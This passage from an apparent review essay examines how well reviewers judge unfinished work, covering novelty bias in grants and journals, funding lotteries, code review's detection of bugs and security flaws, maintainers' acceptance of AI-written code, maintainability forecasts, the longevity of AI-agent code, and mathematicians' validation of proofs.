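This result may not conflict with the one from the grant competition, because the two studies measured different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues based their novelty score on the most unusual journal pairs in a paper's reference list and scored separately how conventional its typical pair was, so a paper could be both novel and conventional. The journals' acceptance rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth of papers than for the least conventional fifth. That difference was much larger than the one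 for novelty, although *Cell* preferred less conventional papers.

The grant study measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that were new, so the most novel proposals had to be unfamiliar in many ways. Evaluators at most of the journals might have disliked such work too. Evaluators in both studies may like one surprising element in otherwise familiar work but resist work that is unfamiliar throughout.

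The journal data also lack many rejected papers, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a paper's novelty only if it was eventually published somewhere. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. If the novel ones were less likely to be published elsewhere, the data exaggerate how well novel submissions do.

Even so, unbiased reviewers might mark down novel proposals and welcome novel papers. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, assume that scientists value research that changes their beliefs. A result can change a reviewer's mind only if she doubted it beforehand, and that doubt counts against the proposal. In the earlier example, she would rate the novel project at 8 and the conventional one at 10. If the novel project succeeds, she sees a paper worth 80, but she may never see the nine in ten such projects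 that fail.

Journals do reject some important papers. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) found that three elite journals had rejected 14 of the most highly cited manuscripts in the study's sample, 12 of them without outside review. But highly cited papers aren't necessarily novel, and some of these may have been better suited to specialist journals. A journal that can publish only a small share of its submissions will also reject many good papers, however well it chooses.

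Rejections are usually informative. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers received, on average, only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that later published them. The journal's prestige can't explain this gap, since the papers compared appeared in the same journal.

### Lotteries and golden tickets

A funder worried about a bias against novelty can give less weight to reviewers' rankings. Since 2019, the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program has awarded small grants for risky research partly by lottery among proposals that a jury considers good enough to fund. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* compares the program with the fund's ordinary grants. Novelty was more strongly associated with winning a grant in 1000 Ideas, and applicants' past citations mattered less. Citations to its projects also varied more,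 and about a quarter of its grant holders said they had failed to achieve their original objectives.

Vingre attributes the change in what gets funded to the lottery. But the program also asks for risky ideas, tells applicants that failure is acceptable and hides their names at first, and any of these could have increased the number of novel projects. A lottery can remove bias from the final ranking, but it can't help a novel proposal the jury has already rejected. A funder would expect riskier projects to have more variable citations, and that variability doesn't show that the average project was better.

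Lotteries could still help researchers find out whether evaluators undervalue novelty, because they show how some projects turn out that a panel would have ranked too low to fund. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this to measure the effect of the money, comparing 88 winners and losers over an average of 3.8 years. A test for bias against novelty would need many more projects, and also more time if novel projects gain recognition as slowly as the papers from 2001.

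Another option is a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer choose one proposal per funding round, whatever the other reviewers think (Feliciani, 2026, *Wildcard in the review panel*). Suppose four reviewers give a proposal scores of 10, 4, 4 and 4. Its average is 5.5, so it loses to a proposal that everyone gives a 6, unless the reviewer who gave it a 10 uses a golden ticket. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that experiments have rarely explored how funders should combine reviews, so there is little evidence on whether such rules improve results. Golden tickets would help novel research most if it divided reviewers more than other research does. Neither the grant competition nor the journal study found that it did, so golden tickets may mainly help proposals that are controversial for other reasons.

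## Does code review identify the changes that will fail?

Software teams judge far more intermediate steps than grant panels do, and their records often show which ones later needed repair. In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a program, and colleagues read it before it becomes part of the shared code. Reviewers usually look for defects and possible improvements without running the program, discuss them with the programmer, and then accept the change, reject it or ask for another version (Davila and Nunes, 2021, *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*).

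*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal code review method from 1976, in which a trained moderator led a small team through the code in a meeting. Its inventor, Fagan, reported that these inspections found most errors before testing began, up to 80% in some cases. Most teams have since replaced the meetings with written comments that reviewers make in their own time, so his figures may not apply to today's reviewers.

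### How many approved changes contain bugs?

At Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewers are supposed to approve a change if they believe it does no harm and has suitable tests. *Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 approvals of changes made in 2013 and linked 54% of them to later bugs.

They made these links with a standard algorithm that works backwards from a repair. Suppose somebody fixes a bug in the booking system by rewriting line 40. The algorithm looks up the previous change to line 40 and marks it as the source of the bug if that change came before anyone reported the problem.

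This method can wrongly identify a change as the cause of a bug. Mozilla keeps bug reports and requests for new features in the same system, and Kononenko and colleagues couldn't separate them, so they treated every later change as a bug fix. If a programmer rewrites line 40 to let customers cancel appointments, the algorithm marks the change that introduced the old line as the cause of a bug, even though that line worked as intended. The researchers also checked 429 of the algorithm's links by hand and found that 39 (9%) involved only formatting, comments or blank lines.

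The algorithm also misses some bugs. It can't identify the change that caused a bug when the fix only adds lines. The researchers followed the changes only until mid-2014, so they couldn't count bugs fixed after that. But feature requests are common in most projects, so 54% is probably too high. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 74% depending on the project, including 30% and 42% for Mozilla in earlier years.

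### Does review reduce bugs?

A bug rate for approved changes is hard to interpret without knowing how many bugs there would have been without review. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, compared reviewed and unreviewed changes in three open-source projects: part of the Android operating system, the LibreOffice office suite, and the numerical computing program Scilab. They used a similar algorithm but counted only bugs that were confirmed and fixed.

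| Project | Reviewed changes that introduced a bug | Unreviewed changes that introduced a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 5% | 17% |
| LibreOffice | 3% | 6% |
| Scilab | 5% | 13% |

The Scilab comparison is the weakest because only 15 of the unreviewed changes introduced a bug. The 17% figure for Android may be too low, since the paper's counts imply 26%.

Reviewed changes did far better here than at Mozilla. The projects differ, but the stricter definition of a bug probably explains much of the gap. The same reviewers could look careless or excellent depending on the definition used.

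If the reviewed changes were initially as buggy as the unreviewed ones, review removed about half the bugs in LibreOffice, 60% in Scilab and 70% in Android. Most changes caused no known bug, whether or not they were reviewed, so an approval was very likely to be right even if the reviewer had barely looked at the code.

That starting assumption may be wrong, because nobody chose at random which changes to review. Bavota and Russo compared the sizes of the changes, since larger changes are more likely to contain bugs. In LibreOffice and Scilab, the reviewed changes were slightly larger and still had fewer bugs. In Android, the unreviewed changes were larger, which might explain some of the difference in bugs. Other differences could also matter, for example if programmers skip review when they are in a hurry.

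Code review can also reduce bugs even if reviewers can't tell which of the changes they approve are most likely to fail. A reviewer who notices a bug usually asks the author to fix it, and an author who expects a review may take more care.

### Can a team tell which approvals are risky?

If reviewers' attention prevents bugs, the parts of a program that get more of it should have fewer bugs after release. An influential study reported this pattern and estimated that parts with little participation in review had up to five extra defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original study's data and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other factors the models included. Models that left out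 all the review measures predicted defects as well as or better than models that included them.

This doesn't contradict Bavota and Russo. Chrome requires a review of every change, so Krutauz and colleagues compared more review with less, and a longer discussion isn't necessarily a more careful one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because undiscussed changes in their data tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

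The best predictors of defects after release were a component's past defects, its size and who had worked on it. A team can look these up without reading the new code. At Mozilla, Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers missed more bugs when changes were larger, when they had more reviews waiting and when they were less experienced. But each of their models accounted for only 12% to 17% of the variation in which approved changes had bugs.

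None of these studies asked reviewers to estimate how risky each change was, so we don't know whether their estimates would have been better than these predictions. One hint that reviewers sometimes noticed trouble is that, across Mozilla as a whole, the changes they commented on most were slightly more likely to contain bugs, even after adjusting for size. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who writes many comments may be worried about the change. One Mozilla developer complained that nobody checks whether authors act on such comments.

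### Which security flaws do reviewers miss?

Security flaws are a harder test of code review because a program can work normally for years before an attacker finds one. Reviewers catch some of them. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, about one per 650 requests. The count doesn't measure how many flaws reviewers missed.

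Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, found 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw and 374 that had approved code containing one. The reviews were of changes to Chromium OS, the open-source version of the system that runs Google's laptops.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
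| Failing to release a resource, such as memory, after use | 71 | 4 |
| Mistakes in coordinating tasks that run at the same time | 182 | 23 |
| Incorrect calculations | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input from outside | 9 | 72 |
| Letting people do things they have no permission to do | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers nearly always caught code that failed to release memory, but nearly always missed code that used memory after releasing it. Paul and colleagues attribute the difference to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can often see from a few lines that a function never releases its memory, but may have to trace the memory through the whole program to discover that another function will use it after its release. Input checks are difficult for a similar reason, because a reviewer may have to run the code to see what a strange input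 does.

Reviewers caught 58% of the flaws counted (516 of 890), but the share for all flaws could be different, because the count excludes flaws that nobody has discovered. Paul and colleagues found the successes by searching comments for words such as "race", "overflow" and "permission", and the failures by searching a list of flaws that the project had later fixed. The search words may also have favored some types of flaw over others, but several were about permissions, so this probably can't explain why reviewers so rarely caught permission flaws.

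Reviewers on Chromium OS were more likely to miss security flaws when a change touched many directories, and also when they had done more reviews. At Mozilla, by contrast, Kononenko and colleagues found that more experienced reviewers were less likely to miss bugs. Perhaps experienced reviewers on Chromium OS are given the hardest changes, or perhaps general experience doesn't help much with security.

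### Flaws planted by researchers

Experimenters can measure detection rates properly by planting the flaws themselves. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. Each version had one of two flaws. One let an attacker type database commands into a form, a well-known attack that textbooks describe. The other let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days and receive money instead of paying.

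Reviewers found the textbook flaw much more often, although both flaws came from a failure to check input and needed the same kind of fix. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again. Many who had missed the flaw now found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) never did, even with the warning and all the code they needed on one page.

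A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether reviewers find more security problems when asked to look for them from the start. Reviewers saw a code change with two planted flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly, and it revealed private information in an error message. Of the 33 reviewers given no special instructions, 21% found the password flaw and 3% (one person) found the other. Of the 41 told to focus on security, 61% found the password flaw and 46% found the other.

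The instructed reviewers had eight times the odds of finding a vulnerability, which the paper describes as being eight times more likely to find one. The probability of finding the password flaw only roughly tripled. It rose much more for the error message, but that estimate is very imprecise because it relies on a comparison with a single success.

Adding a checklist brought no significant improvement, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. People had missed the flaws partly because they were thinking about something else. One reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". An instruction can correct that, but it can't help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe. Several reviewers who had the checklist still missed the password flaw for this reason.

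Reviewers seldom discuss security in ordinary work. Research on the Chromium browser, which the paper on input validation cites, found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. AI assistance may not direct reviewers' attention to the most serious problems. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers who have it report more minor defects but no more severe ones.

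These detection rates don't account for false alarms. Every change in the two experiments contained a flaw, so a reviewer who called all code unsafe would have had a good chance of scoring well. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may simply have been quicker to raise an alarm.

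Suppose 10 in 1,000 changes contain a certain flaw, and a reviewer who is looking for it catches six of them but raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound changes. Of her 105 warnings, 99 are false, so only about 6% are right. Her review may still be worthwhile, because checking a warning can take minutes and a security breach can be extremely expensive. But a warning by itself would be poor evidence that the change will fail.

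### Would another reviewer accept the same change?

Even when a change works, reviewers may disagree about whether it is good enough. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects. The maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed changes without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them.

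The sample included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. The 95% interval is wide, from about 54% to 80%, because there were so few changes, but one acceptance clearly didn't guarantee another. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed somewhat more.

On average, the maintainers rated the 47 changes they turned down as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, and they gave 85% of them a rating of at least 80%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about the last improvements a change needed. A yes-or-no verdict exaggerates such differences, because a maintainer who rates a change at 88% may reject it while another who rates it at 92% accepts it.

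Some of the rejections may not have been due to inconsistency. The maintainers looked at old versions of their projects without the usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can rise over time. Whatever the reason, a programmer whose change is rejected can't safely conclude that it was bad.

The maintainers also reviewed 265 AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. The models, all released by late 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had one attempt at each problem and could not respond to comments. The maintainers accepted between a third and a half of these changes. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

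Dividing by 68% is correct only if maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accept 68% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 29% of the changes are good, not the 50% that the division gives. So the adjustment could make the AI changes look better than they were.

The maintainers rejected some changes for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, some for breaking other parts of the program, and some for not solving the original problem despite passing the tests. A user might notice the last two kinds of problem. A rejection for style is a judgment about what the code will be like to work with later, and METR didn't follow any of the changes to check whether those judgments were right. Its main results therefore measure how well the changes met these maintainers' standards and how much those standards vary, but not whether the rejected changes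 would have caused trouble.

In a small check that comes closer to measuring accuracy, METR also gave the maintainers 31 AI-written changes that had failed the automated tests. The changes covered 27 problems, and the maintainers accepted a change for only one problem. They accepted changes that had passed far more often, so they could apparently recognize most of the failing changes without running the tests themselves.

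## Can developers foresee maintainability and technical debt?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected some working code because they expected it to be a nuisance later. They were forecasting the code's maintainability, or how easily programmers will be able to correct, adapt and extend it. Programmers use the metaphor of technical debt for design shortcuts that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. If a team keeps the booking system's awkward storage format, for example, the "interest" on the debt is the extra time spent whenever somebody has to work around the format.

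A proper test of such forecasts needs several programs that do the same job, a ranking of them made in advance, and programmers who then do the same work on each program. Simula, a research laboratory in Norway, paid for such a test, though few organizations would.

### Four versions of one program

Simula needed a web system to keep records of its own studies. It hired four consultancies to each build one independently from the same specification, at prices from €18,020 (system C) to €61,070 (system D). Two software engineers, one with more than 20 years of experience and the other with ten, then read all four programs and ranked them by how easy they would be to maintain. When Simula later replaced its website platform, the systems stopped working, so it hired six developers to do the same three jobs on them: fetch data from the new platform, replace the login and add a new kind of report.

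*Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) compared the rankings with the hours the developers spent and the defects they introduced. It also used automatic tools to count each program's code smells, which are patterns that supposedly signal bad design, such as a class that does far too much.

| System | Expert 1's rank | Expert 2's rank | Code smells | Average hours | Average defects (weighted) |
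|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 111 | 83.6 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 161 | 130.8 | 21 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 44 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 97 | 62.7 | 10 |

The systems ranked C, D, A, B from best to worst on both hours and defects. For four systems, a forecast's rank correlation with this order is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared rank differences, so a completely reversed forecast scores −1. Expert 1 misplaced A and C by two ranks each, which gives 1 − (4 + 4)/10 = 0.2. Expert 2 misplaced A by two ranks, C by three and B by one, which gives 1 − (4 + 9 + 1)/10 = −0.4. The smell count matched the order exactly and scores 1.0.

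The two experts agreed with each other much more closely than with the outcome, with a correlation of 0.8 between their rankings. Anda recorded their reasons in *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* in 2007, before anyone knew how the maintenance would go. The experts chose their own criteria and never communicated, yet they looked for much the same things. Of 11 desirable characteristics, including simplicity, clear naming and a sensible division into layers, system A had all 11 and system C had one.

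C turned out to be the easiest to change. One developer called it "messy" but easy to learn, and another said it was maintainable because it was small. The developers who worked on A, the experts' favorite, complained about duplicated code and confusing design.

### Six developers and four systems

These results depend on very little data. Each developer did the jobs on two systems, but the second took only about half as long because the developers had learned from the first and could reuse some of their code, so Yamashita and Counsell counted only the first round. That left two developers each for systems A and C and one each for B and D.

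The two developers who worked on A took 57 and 110 hours. If Simula had hired only the faster one, A would have taken the fewest hours of the four systems. The correlation with hours would then have been 0.8 for Expert 1 and 0.4 for the smell count. A perfect score on four systems isn't very surprising anyway. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right, and the study compared five rankings.

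Yamashita and Counsell concluded that expert judgment was the most accurate approach, although the smell count scored higher in their own comparison. They sorted the four systems into high, medium and low maintainability. The smell count put three systems in the right class, and the experts' merged verdict put two. The experts' score also depended on how Yamashita and Counsell merged the verdicts. They placed C above B, while Anda's combined ranking placed B above C. Anda's order would have put only D in the right class.

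One of their reasons for preferring the experts was that a smell count mostly measures size. Seven of the 12 kinds of smell were more common in longer classes. System B had the most smells, but it also had more than 26,000 lines of code, while the others had roughly 6,000 to 10,000 each. Ranking the systems by length alone gives a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Using smells per line instead of the total made the forecast much worse. B had the fewest smells per line, so the hardest system was ranked as the easiest, and the correlation with the outcome was −0.2.

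Their other reason was that the experts' written report contained more than a ranking. In it, the experts described C as difficult to maintain but possibly easy to change in small ways, and said that nobody could realistically extend it very far. They recommended A for extensions that weren't too large and D for larger ones. The three jobs amounted to a fairly small extension, taking roughly 60 hours altogether, and C did well.

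This is a weak defense of the experts' judgment of C, because a report that a system is hard to maintain in general but easy to change a little is consistent with almost any result. This defense also makes their judgment of A look worse, since they expected A to be the best choice for exactly this kind of work and it came third. The project included no large extension, so it didn't test their prediction that C couldn't grow.

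The experts may have been answering a different question. The four systems were so simple that Simula had asked the experts to consider each design's consequences on a larger scale and over a longer term. The value of unfinished work depends on what comes next as well as on who does it. A design with clean layers may be worth the extra work over ten years of additions, but for someone who has to replace the login, it may just be more code to read.

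Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012), in *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, tried other measures on the same systems and found that they contradicted one another. Only size and low cohesion (classes whose parts have little to do with each other) were strongly associated with the effort required. Their study used the same four systems and six developers, so it isn't independent confirmation of the first study. But for someone choosing a system for a small job, size would have been a better guide than the experts' rankings.

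### Benchmarks that treat opinion as the truth

Most tests of maintainability tools can't show whether experts foresee maintenance problems, because they use experts' opinions as the correct answers. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill compared several tools on 304 files from open-source Java projects in *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024). At least three professionals had rated each file, and the majority decided whether it counted as maintainable. One tool, CodeScene, beat the "average human expert", meaning it agreed with the majority more often than a typical rater did. Two of the three researchers work for the company that makes CodeScene.

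A tool that ranked Simula's system A first and system C near the bottom would have scored extremely well on a benchmark like this. The professionals also disagreed substantially on 17% of the files, so the ratings treated as ground truth depended partly on who gave them.

The main score, F1, is also hard to interpret. It combines the share of files a judge calls maintainable that really are maintainable with the share of all maintainable files that the judge finds. The average expert scored 0.88, but because 78% of the files were maintainable, a judge who called every file maintainable would have scored the same. The experts' pairwise accuracy of 83% shows that they weren't guessing, but that figure still measures agreement with other experts.

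Other researchers measure the code instead of relying on opinion. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (Roehm, Veihelmann and colleagues, 2018) tested ten common beliefs on 6,897 projects and found no support for most of them, including the belief that large programs are less maintainable. It measured maintainability by the share of a program's code that had an undesirable feature, such as being in a very long file. A huge program can do well on such measures and still take weeks to understand. System B had the lowest density of smells, but the developer who worked on it spent a long time just learning how it worked.

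Some studies do compare the tools' ratings with later problems. Borg and Tornhill's company had previously found that files with the worst CodeScene scores contained 15 times as many defects as healthy files and took 124% longer to change. However, a file that handles a difficult problem may score badly and be slow to change, whoever writes it. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) reports only small effects for SonarQube, a widely used rival.

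### Estimating repair times

SonarQube also estimates how long each problem will take to fix and adds up the estimates to get a program's total technical debt. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) explains that each rule usually assigns either a fixed time or a fixed time plus an increment. For an overcomplicated function, the estimate is five minutes plus one minute for every point of complexity above a threshold. A function 20 points over the threshold therefore gets 25 minutes, regardless of how much of the program relies on it or whether its author has left.

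Lenarduzzi and colleagues found these estimates inaccurate and generally too high, according to Borg and colleagues. The number of rule violations in a file also did not correlate with how long programmers took to fix issues there. As with forecasts of experiments, scaling the estimates down could correct the overall overestimation but wouldn't help a team choose which problem to fix first.

Actual repair times for technical debt vary widely. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) measured the time from report to repair in two open-source projects, Hadoop and Camel. The median was 25 hours and the mean was 872 hours, or more than five weeks. Among 100 repairs with this median and mean, the faster half would account for at most 1,250 of about 87,000 hours. Knowing how long a typical repair takes would therefore barely help anyone predict the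 total delay, because they would have to recognize the few repairs that will take much longer.

These hours include nights, weekends and months in which nobody worked on the problem, so they don't measure labor and can't be compared directly with SonarQube's minutes. They also leave out the 28% of reported debt that nobody had resolved. Nobody recorded programmers' forecasts at the start, so we can't tell from these hours how well people estimate repairs; the person who wrote a shortcut might have known that removing it would take a month.

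Even with a good estimate of the repair time, a team can't decide whether a repair is worthwhile without knowing how much the debt will slow down future work. Researchers who study this slowdown often start with the same doubtful estimates of repair time. For example, *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time* (2024) measures a component's debt by dividing SonarQube's estimate of its total repair time by the component's size.

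### Redundant code and polite reviewers

AI coding agents, which write changes and submit them to a project for approval, have made it much more important to know whether reviewers can foresee maintenance problems. The public dataset AIDev contains more than 930,000 changes that five agents had proposed by August 2025.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tested whether agents write functions that a project already has. Such duplication is a kind of technical debt, because a programmer who fixes a mistake in one copy may not know about the other. For 617 changes to crewAI, an open-source Python project, the researchers used a language model to compare each new function with every existing one. They scored each change by its closest match, with 1 as the maximum similarity. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. If changes that add no functions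 score zero, part of this gap may exist only because agents add functions more often.

Huang and colleagues then used another model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on 3,858 changes to many Python projects. Comments on the agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's changes. They conclude that reviewers miss the redundancy in the agents' code because the code looks plausible.

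That may be true, but emotions are a poor measure of what a reviewer has noticed. A reviewer can write "we already have a function for this" in a neutral tone, and many people see little point in getting angry with a machine. The researchers also measured redundancy in only one project but emotions across many, and they didn't check whether reviewers of the most redundant changes had mentioned the duplication.

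Redundancy is only a predictor of later trouble. In one old business system that Yamashita and Counsell describe, modules with duplicated code took more effort to maintain but were more reliable than the others. To find out how much trouble the agents' code causes, researchers have to follow it after a project accepts it.

### What happens to AI code after approval?

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the code that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they recorded whether anyone changed or deleted it and the kind of change. Programmers and agents together changed the agents' lines at 1.11 times the rate for human lines in the same project. The 95% interval runs from 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference.

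The reasons for the changes differed. Agents' lines needed corrective maintenance, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate than human lines, though this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 108%. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. Agents' lines had fewer formatting and release-related changes, which helps explain why the overall rates were so similar.

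Xia and Miller also looked for features of a project that predicted how much maintenance its AI code needed compared with its human code. The clearest predictor was the share of changes the project accepted without review. Each additional ten percentage points was associated with about 6% more maintenance, though the interval runs from almost nothing to about 12%. Reviewers may stop some of the code that would cause trouble, or projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too. The six features the researchers tested, including SonarQube's measure of technical debt at the start of the year, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

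*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found more favorable results for agents' code in a different set of projects. It tracked about 649,000 lines of code from 215 projects in the AIDev dataset until the end of 2025. By then, 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines had been changed. Within the same project, the rate of change was 17% lower for agents' lines than for human lines.

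These figures give every accepted change the same weight, regardless of length. Suppose one person adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody ever touches. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the contributions have. When the researchers counted every line equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

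In November 2026, the same team showed how much such choices matter by analyzing the lines in 88 ways (*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Half of the analyses covered agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, and half covered Devin, which its makers offer as an autonomous engineer. The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of their 44 analyses and changed sooner in one. The other 19 showed no difference.

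In comparisons across projects, Devin's code changed at 0.90 times the human rate when the researchers counted lines, but at 1.19 times when they counted contributions. The results differed because a single contribution contained 42% of Devin's lines, and few of those lines changed.

The treatment of uncertainty mattered even more. If one person reformats a thousand lines in an afternoon, a simple analysis counts that one decision as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers deliberately made this mistake, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, about as many as chance would produce. Within projects, no analysis showed a difference, but the data were so limited that only a roughly threefold difference would have been detectable.

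The team also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective maintenance on its own data. Agents' code needed bug fixes at 0.68 times the rate of human code when keyword rules identified the fixes, and at 1.37 times when a language model did. Neither figure was statistically significant, but the second deserves more weight because the language models' labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. The second figure is also close to the 1.49 that Xia and Miller found with the same type of statistical model. After correction for labeling errors, about a quarter of the commits (saved sets of changes) that modified existing code fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written that code. Agents' code may well have needed more bug fixes, but how many more is very uncertain.

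Differences between agents can be larger than the difference between agents and people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that programmers reversed 11.5% of people's changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% by Devin. People may give these agents different kinds of work, so the ranking doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of their code. Kraishan identified reversals by searching for later commits to the most heavily edited file, so the counts could include reversals of somebody else's change.

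Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, because code can also last when nobody uses it or when developers are afraid to change it. The developer who worked on Simula's system B avoided reorganizing its code because that seemed too risky. System B was the least maintainable of the four systems, but it might have ranked best on how long its lines survived.

### Predicting a change's fate when it is accepted

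In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict which files would change again after an agent had worked on them. The best of the models that used the words in the code had a pairwise accuracy of 70%. A much simpler model that used only the file's length and the number of changes in the previous three months reached 78%. This matches the finding that a component's size and past defects were among the best predictors of bugs that reviewers miss.

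An accuracy of 78% is useful for deciding which files to check again, but a later change to a file isn't necessarily a problem. About 80% of the files changed again before the end of 2025, often to add a feature. The models that used the code only counted words and short phrases, without working out what it did. An experienced reviewer might do better, but the study didn't ask reviewers for predictions.

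The models were much worse at identifying which new lines would change. Among the 10% of lines in each file that the model rated most likely to change, 36.7% did, compared with 30.1% of lines picked at random and 39.7% of the longest lines. Predicting when a file would change was also difficult. Models chose among four periods, from less than a day to more than a month, and scored 0.31 on a measure where guessing gives 0.25. The most useful predictor was how often the file had changed recently.

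## How well do people judge unfinished proofs and game positions?

Researchers can often check a judgment about a half-finished mathematical solution or a board game position the same day, whereas it can take months to find out whether a piece of code was worth building on. In mathematics, they can have a language model finish the solution 20 times and count how often it reaches the right answer. In chess, they can compare the judgment with the evaluation of an engine far stronger than any human player.

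Most research on mathematicians measures whether they can tell if a finished argument is valid, which is easier than judging an unfinished one. Someone who can't recognize a mistake in a complete proof is very unlikely to judge an incomplete one well.

### Recognizing a valid proof

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) asked eight American undergraduates to judge four short arguments by earlier students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, but only one succeeded. At first, the undergraduates got 15 of the 32 judgments right (47%), which Selden and Selden compare to chance. This comparison is a little harsh, because the undergraduates could also answer "unsure" and did so nine times. They got 15 of the other 23 judgments right (65%).

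After a second reading and questions from the interviewer, who never told them which arguments were correct, the students got 26 of 32 judgments right (81%). But three of the four arguments were wrong, so a student who rejected all four would have scored 75%.

The argument that initially fooled the most students began by assuming that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it was supposed to prove. Four of the eight students accepted it at first and two rejected it, but by the end seven rejected it. Selden and Selden observed that the students mostly checked notation and individual calculations, and seldom the structure of the argument.

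Mathematicians are far better at this. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave six arguments, including the same four, to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students in England. Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 judgments, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54. One argument relied on the false claim that any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 21 is a counterexample, since its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3. Eight of the 18 students accepted this argument.

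On the other three arguments, the mathematicians split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6, so two mathematicians picked at random would have disagreed about any one of these arguments slightly more than half the time. The three included the only argument that Selden and Selden considered valid.

### Missed errors or different standards?

The mathematicians may have disagreed because some missed an error that others noticed, or because they had different standards for a proof. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, found good evidence of different standards when he asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while judging the same four student arguments and then some harder ones.

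One of the student arguments goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This step is legitimate if the reader already knows that a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. All eight mathematicians realized this, but they disagreed about whether a student could leave that fact out. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said he couldn't decide without knowing whether the student's class had already proved the fact.

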